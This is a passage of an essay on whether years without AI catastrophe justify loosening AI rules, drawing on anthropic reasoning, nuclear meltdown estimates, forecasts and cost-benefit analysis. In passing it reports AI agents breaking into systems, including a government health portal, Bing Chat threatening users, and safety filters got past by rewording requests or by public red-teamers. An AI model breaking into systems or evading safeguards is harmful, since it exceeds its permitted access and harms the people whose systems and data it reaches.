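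Commenters on Eli Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about the paper, looked for exceptions. In one example, the risk of extinction at the end of a year is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. Someone alive the next year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%. It would stay at 50% only if we assumed, oddly, that we are equally likely to find ourselves in any period of history and that, within a period, the number of possible worlds where anyone is still alive doesn't matter. None of the commenters defended this assumption. Adding a second inhabited planet changed the answer from 36% to about 38% on one theory of how to reason about one's place among observers, but not on the main alternative.

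Will Howard, another commenter, thought survivors should at least act more cautiously, because only people with reassuring evidence would be alive to decide. He withdrew the objection after simulating the choice and finding that ordinary updating gave survivors the best strategy.

Thomas's argument has one contestable step. Some theories hold that merely learning which person you are can change the probability of events that affect how many people exist. Thomas thinks that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on such theories, and someone who disagrees could still believe in a small anthropic shadow. But few people would accept the assumptions needed to make survival uninformative.

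His reply also helps sceptics of AI risk, who list past predictions of extinction that failed. The survivorship objection to these lists is too strong, because someone is more likely to be alive to compile a list if the predictions were wrong. Surviving ten independent warnings, each of a 10% risk of extinction, favours there having been no danger over the warnings having been right by nearly 3 to 1, the same ratio as for disasters that leave witnesses.

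### A bound from 200,000 years

Humans have survived long enough for their record to be very informative about the natural risk of extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that record to put an upper limit on the annual chance of extinction from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. If the rate of extinction is μ per year, the probability of surviving at least t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would last that long only about once in a million times, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With a risk of 1 in 87,000, it would last that long 10% of the time, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. If the record begins with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the second limit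 falls to 1 in 870,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accounted for the anthropic shadow. A species may need a long time to develop science, in which case any species able to do this calculation would find a long history behind it, however great the danger. They tried four models of how long the development takes. If it depends on a single chance event, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, even if that event would normally take billions of years. This is because if species usually died out within 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would find a history of about 1,000 years, whereas ours is 200 times as long.

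The limits fail only if science almost never arises before a species is about 200,000 years old. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because some people in Africa made art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks the limits would hold even then. If humanity needed 200,000 years to develop science and the average species lasted 10,000, our chance of surviving long enough would have been about 1 in 500 million. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against so high a risk, and his calculation gives the same limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had before any correction.

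Evidence from other species, which is less affected by the selection problem, is consistent with the limits. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. There were eighteen mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

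### Why the method fails for new technology

The same formula gives very different limits for shorter records. In the table, "probably" means that a higher risk would have produced the record less than 10% of the time, and "almost certainly" means less than one time in a million.

| Record | Length | Annual risk is probably below | Annual risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No natural extinction of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
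| No nuclear war since there were two nuclear powers | 77 years | 3% | 16% |
| No AI catastrophe | 3 years | 54% | 99% |

The record in the last row provides no reassurance, and we can't extend it by adding the 200,000 years before AI existed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that their limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Early humans faced asteroids, so their survival is evidence about the risk from asteroids, but they did not face nuclear weapons or AI. Ćirković and colleagues also say that deep history is generally of little help in assessing man-made hazards.

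The natural limit can still serve as a baseline. Anyone who thinks a natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made the danger at least 14 times worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the limit to argue that man-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If only one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, his lower figure would put that year's extinction risk at 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious natural limit. Both inputs are guesses, so the calculation shows only how easily a new danger could exceed the natural ones, not that nuclear weapons do.

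### Catastrophes that leave witnesses

Even if Thomas's reply fails, observation selection should barely matter for a catastrophe that kills 51 people, just over the threshold in the American laws. If we put each person's chance of surviving into the formula Ćirković and colleagues use, the corrected risk exceeds the observed risk by less than one part in 100 million. For a nuclear war that killed half of humanity, the correction would at most double the estimate.

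Secrecy can hide much more evidence of danger than the deaths of witnesses can. American officials learned only decades after the Cuban missile crisis that Soviet troops there had held short-range nuclear weapons. Similarly, AI developers found most of the known break-ins by their agents weeks or months later, in their own logs.

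## Whether risk estimates can stand in for missing outcomes

A record without accidents is weak evidence of how large a danger is, so judging a rule by the risk it addressed, rather than by results, requires a separate estimate of that risk. Nuclear power offers a good way to test such estimates, because in 1975 engineers published the estimated odds of a meltdown, and several reactors have melted down since.

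Their estimate was too low for the world as a whole by a factor of about five, but still far better than earlier guesses. No comparable estimate exists for AI, where forecasts of disaster differ by factors of hundreds and nobody can check them. A legislature can still work out how high the risk would have to be to justify a rule, and judge whether a risk that high is plausible.

### How engineers calculate the odds of a meltdown

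*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reduces probabilistic risk assessment to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Analysts start with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and list the barriers that would have to fail before the reactor's core overheated. Multiplying the frequency of the event by the probability that each barrier fails gives the frequency of that path to disaster. Analysts do this for thousands of paths and add up the results. They know from long experience how often pumps and valves fail, and a diagram called a fault tree shows which combinations of failed parts would disable a barrier.

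The plant in the earlier example has two backup generators that each fail one time in 50, and its crew fails to restore power in time one time in ten. If the plant loses its outside electricity once in 20 years on average and these failures are independent, it melts down this way once in 500,000 years (0.05 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10). But if one power cut in 200 comes from a flood that also disables both generators, that path alone leads to a meltdown once in 40,000 years (0.05 × 1/200 × 1/10). An estimate that left it out would make the plant look more than ten times safer than it is.

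### From one in a million to one in 20,000

Before 1975, experts' estimates of reactor risk differed by orders of magnitude, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* by the NRC's historian (Wellock, 2021). A 1957 poll of experts put the chance of a major accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. In the 1960s, one contractor could show from operating data only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years, while a second estimate, based partly on judgement, was so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. General Electric put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion, and outside experts put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

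Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, led the first full risk assessment, the Reactor Safety Study. He had expected to confirm the figure of one in a million, but his final estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once, not from the huge pipe break that regulators had planned for.

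According to an NRC history, an outside review praised the study's method but called some of its calculations "indefensible". The NRC partly rejected the study in 1979. The Three Mile Island accident that March restored the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had identified the weaknesses that led to it.

### Counting the accidents

In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2018) compared the 1975 estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years with the actual record. They counted four core melts in power reactors by the end of 2011: one in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Over 14,766 reactor-years of operation, that is about one per 3,700. With only four events, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548, but it still excludes the 1975 estimate. If that estimate were correct,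 the probability of four or more melts in that time would be less than 1%.

The 1975 study covered only American reactors, however. They had one core melt in about 3,840 reactor-years, and at Rasmussen's rate the chance of at least one was about 17%. The American record is therefore compatible with his estimate, but also with much higher rates.

The observed rate also depends on what people count. Siu and colleagues collected several estimates made after Fukushima, and the table compares some of them.

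| What counts as an accident | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any damaged core in a reactor that ever supplied the grid | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| A shorter list without doubtful cases, counting Fukushima as three | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Core melts in power reactors, counting Fukushima as one (Rose and Sweeting) | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| "Major" accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima only (World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*) | 2 | over 18,500 | 1 in 9,250 |

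Rose and Sweeting count Fukushima once because one tsunami destroyed all three reactors. That is right for estimating how often disasters occur, but an estimate of the chance that a given reactor will melt down should count three meltdowns. The trade body's figure leaves out Three Mile Island, where much less radiation escaped.

The raw data on nuclear accidents are also poor. In *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), Rose and Sweeting complain that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of past accidents, so they relied on lists compiled by a newspaper and an academic. The academic's list has 54 accidents at American reactors, but only about 15 would be expected at the rate elsewhere. The data can't show whether American reactors were less safe or Americans reported more of their accidents.

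### Whether the reactors had changed

Siu and colleagues argue against basing regulation on any estimate made by dividing accidents by reactor-years, because this treats every reactor as identical. Risk assessments of American boiling-water reactors differ by more than a factor of ten, and owners have made many improvements since Three Mile Island. Based on those assessments, the chance of a core-damaging accident somewhere in the United States fell from about 1% a year in the 1990s to about 0.5%, though some of the drop came from changes in how the risk was calculated.

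It is fair to object that an industry learns from its accidents, but an industry could say this after every accident, and then no record could ever count against it. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) reply in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* that insurers' customers also learn from accidents, and insurers still find stable patterns in the losses.

Rose and Sweeting also tested how much operators learned. Using the academic's list, they found that the rate of accidents of all kinds fell from about 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. They found no clear improvement after the first few years when they used the newspaper's shorter list.

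Wheatley and colleagues studied 174 nuclear accidents and found that the rate of costly ones fell, especially after Chernobyl, then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor a year. Among accidents that cost at least $20 million, the median damage fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the worst accidents became much worse than the typical one, and Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of all the damage since 1946. The industry seems to have become good at preventing moderate accidents without reducing the danger of extreme ones.

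"Of Disasters and Dragon Kings", a statistical study of nuclear accidents, estimated an even chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, Chernobyl within 27 and Fukushima within 50. It describes the uncertainty in these figures as "tremendous". Ten years without an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island would hardly refute the estimate, which gave that outcome a 50% chance.

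Analysts can also leave out the events that lead to a disaster. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, the risk assessments that supported reactor licences in Japan covered only events inside the plant, so they excluded tsunamis.

On this evidence, a careful risk assessment is probably right to within a factor of ten, and more likely to be too low than too high. The conventional figure of one in a million was too low by a factor of about 270. NASA's managers also underestimated the risk of the Space Shuttle, while its engineers, who knew how the parts behaved, came close to the actual risk.

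### Forecasts of an AI disaster

Nobody has a long record of how often each barrier against an AI catastrophe fails, so estimates of the risk rely on people's judgement. The most elaborate estimates came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events such as elections) spent months trying to persuade one another. The table shows the results alongside two individual forecasts mentioned earlier. The last column converts each forecast into the constant annual risk that would produce it, although few forecasters think the risk is constant.

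| Forecaster | Event | Estimate | Equivalent annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| AI experts, median | The same | 3% | 0.04% |
| AI experts, 75th percentile | The same | 12% | 0.16% |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | Extinction within ten years | over 10% | over 1% |
| Paul Christiano | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% | 4% |

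The highest annual figure is about 800 times the lowest. This is partly because the events differ, but even on the same question, the estimates of a fairly worried expert and a fairly calm superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. The tournament's organisers reported that few people changed their minds. The tournament also took place before almost all of the clean record, and none of these forecasts concerns an event as small as the one in the American laws.

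### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider AI a normal technology, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

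A forecaster could justify an estimate with similar past events, as car insurers do, but human extinction from AI resembles nothing that has happened. People have compared it to the extinction of animals and to the Industrial Revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither comparison shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

A forecaster could also estimate risk from a tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size to frequency. Forecasters have no such theory for estimating the risk of extinction from today's AI.

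A forecaster's record of accuracy is nearly useless for judging estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event. The other does too, but never gives a figure below 1%, and so greatly overestimates the probability of the rarest events. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

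That figure is so large partly because their forecasters answer different questions, most of which are not about rare events. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and we compared only those with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. This weakens the argument, but it doesn't validate the forecasts of extinction. Nobody has a thousand settled forecasts of rare AI events, and skill at forecasting rare storms might not carry over to AI.

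Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to work on it, and worried people are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high. These biases are plausible, but the nuclear experts underestimated the risk while their government was promoting nuclear power. The direction of the bias probably depends on who makes the estimate.

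The argument is weaker for the catastrophes that the American laws describe, because similar events have already happened. Suppose that cyberattacks costing over $1 billion happen once every two years, and that AI will play the role the laws require in 2% to 20% of them. The annual risk of an attack that meets the legal definition would then be 1% to 10%. An insurer could count past attacks but would still have to guess AI's future share.

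### Deciding without a reliable number

The usual reply is that nobody can avoid using a probability. The $1 billion rule in the earlier example was worth its cost if the annual risk was above 0.2%, so a legislature that rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower, even if nobody states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments owe people a justification before restricting what they do, and shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for harsher rules, but deciding not to act also exposes people to danger based on a belief they may reasonably reject.

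A second reply is that an unreliable estimate can still be used to rank options. Siu and colleagues explain that the NRC often relies on the difference between two calculations for the same plant, because many of the errors affect both. For AI, if two rules cost the same and one removes half of the risk while the other removes a third, the first is better at every level of risk. If removing 80% of the risk cost $3 billion and removing half cost $1 billion, the more expensive rule would be better only if the annual risk of a $1 trillion loss was above about 0.7%. A legislature that was sure only that the risk lay between 0.2% and 0.6% would still know to choose the cheaper rule.

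The third reply is the strongest, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly share it. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One can look for such policies by calculating a rule's break-even risk, the annual risk above which its expected benefit exceeds its cost. If a rule costs C a year and removes a share f of the annual risk of a loss L, its break-even risk is C / (f × L).

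The table applies this to three invented rules. Its last column values each death at $6 million, the figure Wheatley and colleagues use, so the deaths of eight billion people come to $48,000 trillion.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even risk, $10 billion loss | Break-even risk, $1 trillion loss | Break-even risk, everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $20 million | 5% | 4% | 0.04% | 1 in 120 million |
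| Independent testing before release | $1 billion | 50% | 20% | 0.2% | 1 in 24 million |
| A cap on the size of new models | $300 billion | 90% | Never pays | 33% | 1 in 144,000 |

In the earlier example, the annual risk was 5% if the clean record was luck, 1% if the rules were effective and 0.1% if they were unnecessary. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, reporting is worth its cost at all three risk levels, testing is worth its cost at 1% and 5%, and the cap is not worth its cost at any of them. People who disagree about why the record is clean could therefore agree on the reporting rule.

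They would have to agree about the rule's effect, though. A sceptic who thinks reports remove 0.1% of the risk instead of 5% would put the break-even risk at 2%. The sceptic might still accept the rule for other reasons. If reports also helped victims of ordinary break-ins respond sooner, and that was worth $15 million a year, preventing catastrophes would have to justify only $5 million of the cost. If reports removed the original 5% of the risk, the break-even risk would then fall to 0.01%.

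The last column is the most troubling because a large enough loss makes almost any precaution pass a cost-benefit test, however costly it is. The cap is worth its cost if the annual risk of extinction is above 1 in 144,000, and even the median superforecaster's estimate, about 1 in 20,000, is several times higher. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite.

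The break-even method does not solve this problem, but it shows that the decision depends mostly on whether the cap would remove 90% of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, in which case no level of risk would justify it. One reader of their essay asked how they could be so confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk, and suggested that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. That seems right, because someone who distrusts estimates of the danger should be equally wary of estimates of how much a rule would change it.

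A legislature considering a new rule needs to know the risk if companies did whatever they would do without it. That risk is hard to estimate, but it is well defined. The legislature doesn't need a figure for AI risk "without mitigation", which another reader said nobody can define, because companies make their models controllable partly to sell them.

### What can be measured before anything goes wrong

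Before any catastrophe happens, inspectors can check compliance with a rule, and researchers can measure other parts of the chain between the rule and a catastrophe, such as how often a filter blocks dangerous requests, what a model can do with its safeguards removed, and how quickly staff notice a staged break-in. The nuclear engineers also started with parts they could measure, but they had the advantage that a pump usually fails about as often in one plant as in another.

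AI safeguards can behave inconsistently when a request changes only slightly. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 160 dangerous requests, each in 20 versions that differed only in details such as wording, punctuation or capital letters. For most models the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between versions, and for one it varied by 20. These were fairly small models, and another model judged the 35,200 answers, so the exact figures may not apply to the best systems. The researchers compare this with car safety, where engineers understand the physics well enough to expect that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h will also protect them at 60, whereas nobody has a similar theory of why a model refuses one request and answers another.

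Even an accurate test of a safeguard can give a misleading estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests. Someone who rewords a request 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts are independent. A determined attacker might also switch to a model with no filter. If the filter stopped mostly careless amateurs, misuse could fall sharply while the chance of a catastrophe hardly changed. Nuclear accidents followed a similar pattern, in which moderate accidents became cheaper but extreme ones did not.

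Failed tests are easier to interpret. Suppose a $1 billion testing rule is supposed to halve the risk of a $1 trillion loss, but inspectors find that the required tests catch only one dangerous fault in ten. If the rule works only through those tests and the faults are about equally dangerous, it removes at most about 10% of the risk. For the rule to break even, the risk without it would then have to be at least 1% a year, rather than 0.2%.

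## Whether a clean record is a reason to loosen the rules

Several years without a catastrophe are nearly always a weak reason to drop a rule against catastrophe, because there would probably have been none even without the rule. A clean record is a better reason to loosen a rule against common harms, if lawmakers can loosen it a little, watch what happens and reverse the change. Lawmakers also have a good reason to change a rule when tests show that it doesn't work.

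### What voters reward

Natural disasters happen often enough that we can study what politicians do between them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared presidential votes in about 3,100 American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending there in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so a county's usual loyalties can't explain the results.

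Voters rewarded relief spending. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for about every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although it was apparently an excellent investment. Spending 1% more on it, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next election cycle by about 0.105%, or $49 million. A dollar therefore saved about $7 on average in one cycle, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that it saved about $15 in the long run. The margin of error for the single cycle runs from under $2 to about $13, and the next project would probably save less than the average one. Despite these savings, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

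Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward presidents for disaster preparedness, even when a president started and finished a project within one term. They suggest, but did not test, that voters may give no credit for a new levee because they can't see what a flood would have done without it. Relief programmes won votes only when they paid individuals directly, not when they provided shared benefits such as clearing debris.

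A disaster can make preparedness popular for a while. In January 2005 experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but the state took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans, the federal government had expanded its work on the levees after a hurricane in 1965 and planned to finish by 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Katrina arrived.

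In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters care about preventing disasters. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% preferred relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government agreed with the majority. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures, so the support extended to actual votes. Gilens and colleagues think prevention may win few votes because people hear about relief on the news but seldom hear about prevention.

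Their findings are compatible with the earlier study, which measured votes rather than opinions. People can favour prevention and still not reward a politician for a levee they have never heard of. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) adds a model in which politicians' motives are hidden and rational voters re-elect politicians who they know spend too little on prevention. Voters could have the same difficulty with AI, since they may not know whether a senator supports a strict law out of caution or to please a large company that can afford to comply.

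### What this predicts for AI rules

If AI rules resemble levees, legislators who defend them in quiet years will get little credit, and demand for stricter rules will rise after a catastrophe and then fade. But developers notice the cost of the rules every year. The survey evidence gives some hope that legislators could change this by telling people what the rules do. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of the survey's three researchers, says he thinks a backlash is unlikely if prevention spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain why it's needed.

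But those officials would have less evidence to support their explanation. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness because 95% of their county records included at least one damaging event. Nobody can use a record with no catastrophes to calculate how much an AI law saves per dollar.

Unlike a levee budget, a statute stays in force until somebody repeals it, so neglect is more likely to show up in enforcement. A government that has lost interest can leave the law in place but stop hiring people to read the reports developers submit.

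Governments may loosen rules for reasons unrelated to the record. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, before most of them had begun to apply, so there was no record under those duties to consult. The official reasons were simplification and competitiveness. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that the EU mainly gained time.

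### Who has to prove what

Much of the argument over loosening is about the burden of proof. Mani Basharzad of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, argues in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026) that governments should do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. The article was published by the Foundation for Economic Education, an American organisation with similar views. Basharzad was answering economists who want governments to prepare for mass job losses, which he says hardly show in the statistics. Townhall, a conservative website, extends his argument to AI policy in general and argues that lawmakers should respond to the effects AI is having, not those it could have.

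This is a reasonable position on jobs. Unemployment figures come out every month, job losses would probably build up over years, and a government that responded late could still help the people affected a good deal. Under the same standard, a government could act on catastrophes only after the first one had happened.

Letting rules lapse when no harm appears is worse still. Suppose a legislature drops every AI rule after five years without a catastrophe. With the invented risks used earlier, it would drop a rule that cut the annual risk from 5% to 1% about 95% of the time, because a catastrophe would be unlikely with that rule in place. It would drop a rule that left the risk at 5% only 77% of the time. This policy removes effective rules more often than rules that fail to reduce a real risk. Its one merit is that it would also remove nearly every rule against a nonexistent danger.

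The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by an international group of experts, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless or unnecessary rules if they act before they have the evidence, but if they wait for it, they may be too late to prevent the harm.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is also a good reason to require developers to register their models, assess the risks and report incidents, because these requirements would help governments find the evidence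 they lack. The paper lists 15 such measures.

This answers the dilemma well when a rule's only aim is to gather information. Process rules should also be the last to be removed after years with no known incidents, since without them nobody could tell whether there had really been none. Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they describe the costs of such rules as practically negligible. Paperwork is a small burden for OpenAI, but an outside risk assessment could be a large one for a new company.

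The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a stricter AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules. The researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise most demanded strong evidence only for "highly committal policy".

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

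Casper and colleagues suspect that some calls for evidence are made in bad faith. They ask readers to guess which of three statements is about AI. In one, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third comes from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. They say industries used the same tactic over acid rain and the ozone layer. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who broke with the company and called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

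Asking for more evidence of AI catastrophes does resemble what the tobacco companies did, but the resemblance shows less than it seems to. By 1965 the Surgeon General had already reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and there were patients who had it, so the companies were denying existing evidence. There are no victims of AI catastrophes to count, so someone who says the evidence is thin may be right. Honest people also asked for evidence about the Y2K bug, and they were right to ask for it about embedded chips.

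We can learn little from a quiet period about a harm that takes longer than that period to develop. Lung cancer, for example, usually takes decades to appear, so the first generation of heavy smokers had a fairly clean record for years.

Evidence about AI can also be thin because companies don't share it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 people who signed a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute its argument, just as Anthropic's commercial interest in its warnings doesn't make them false.

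The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) argues that people can foresee unprecedented disasters. It cites the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens, the volcano's first in over a century, and the attacks of 11 September 2001, before which the FBI had information about terrorists training to fly. Neither example is very good. Geologists knew how volcanoes behave and that this one had erupted before, and the FBI's information looks much clearer in hindsight than it did among that year's other warnings, most of which came to nothing. The examples show that warning signs can precede a first disaster, which is a reason to look for them, but not how often such signs are followed by one.

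### The case for letting rules go

Those who want to loosen the rules have stronger arguments than the clean record. The burdens of a rule are certain and immediate, while its benefits may not exist. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dismissed Dario Amodei's proposals as a "DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it shows only that industries can bear the burden, since they could also thrive under rules that achieve nothing.

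Unnecessary rules can also last a long time. A company that has already hired its compliance staff loses little if the rule stays. The rule also makes it harder for new firms to compete, as Basharzad points out, which gives established firms a reason not to campaign for repeal. A writer in the Washington Examiner fears that a government that tightens the rules for today's models will impose harsher ones on each stronger generation. Voters may not correct such mistakes. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the government may have focused too much on airline security after 2001 because travellers can see it. Visible precautions could therefore stay in place after they stop being useful, just as invisible ones lapse too early.

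The most serious objection is that some supporters of regulation would let nothing count against a rule. If a clean record means the rule works and a catastrophe means it should be stricter, no review could ever end in repeal. Supporters who accept that a clean record proves little have to say what else would count against the rule. Giving the law an expiry date forces that discussion. This does no harm if legislators then look at all the evidence, but it becomes the bad five-year test above if they ask only whether a catastrophe has happened.

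### Ending an agreement to limit AI

The problem is hardest for the strictest rules. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that China and NATO members agree to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and asks when they should raise the cap. He examined eight existing treaties or pairs of treaties, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer. These mostly set out how a country may leave, and none sets out what would have to happen for its limits to end because they had served their purpose.

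Finke considers using the absence of AI incidents as a signal for raising the cap. People would still use models at least as powerful as today's under the cap, so incidents could happen, and he treats them as a sign that raising it would be unwise. Their absence would be only "weak evidence" for raising it, mainly because safety under the cap doesn't show that development without it would be safe.

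Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.1% with the cap and either 0.1% or 10% without it. Ten years without a catastrophe under the cap are equally probable in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the clean record is no evidence about what would happen if the cap were removed. The record could be informative only if the two risks had a common cause, for example if whatever made weak models misbehave also made strong ones misbehave.

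Finke also objects that someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage incidents. It seems at least as likely that a developer eager to train larger models would hide its incidents.

He grades the possible conditions by how accurately they track the real danger, how easily countries could verify them, and how much freedom they leave each country. He also considers precedent, but gives it the least weight.

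| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Ease of verifying | Freedom for each country | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the cap stays unless all agree | Medium | High | Low | The cap could outlast the danger |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | Developers could prepare to train huge models the day it expires |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Countries dispute who may leave, as they did over North Korea and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty |
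| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Safety under the cap is not safety without it |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | It needs perhaps unprecedented cooperation |
| Progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Nobody agrees how much progress is enough |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Countries may never agree on them |

Finke's grades for the absence of incidents seem too high. OpenAI took weeks to find its agents' break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, and officials still can't say how much AI contributed to some attacks, so countries would struggle to verify that no incidents had occurred. Finke's own argument suggests that "low" would be a fairer grade for accuracy too.

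Progress on safety is the most accurate condition because it concerns the danger itself, but a clean result can mislead here too. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. They often got harmful answers, but none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The first result would therefore have been a poor reason for a government to raise its cap.

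Finke's recommendation combines several of the conditions. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. A country could leave on four months' notice, so that the signatories could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

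Finke's proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which countries agreed to study the ozone layer before they agreed to limit anything. Finke reverses the order because AI moves faster, so the limits come first and countries use the time to work out how to lift them. This seems right, but it matters a great deal what happens by default when the agreement's term ends. If the agreement expires unless everybody extends it, a country that wants the cap gone can keep rejecting the proposed conditions for lifting it until the term runs out. Finke mentions that a chosen group of signatories could decide instead, which would reduce this danger if no single country in the group had a veto.

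### When quiet should count

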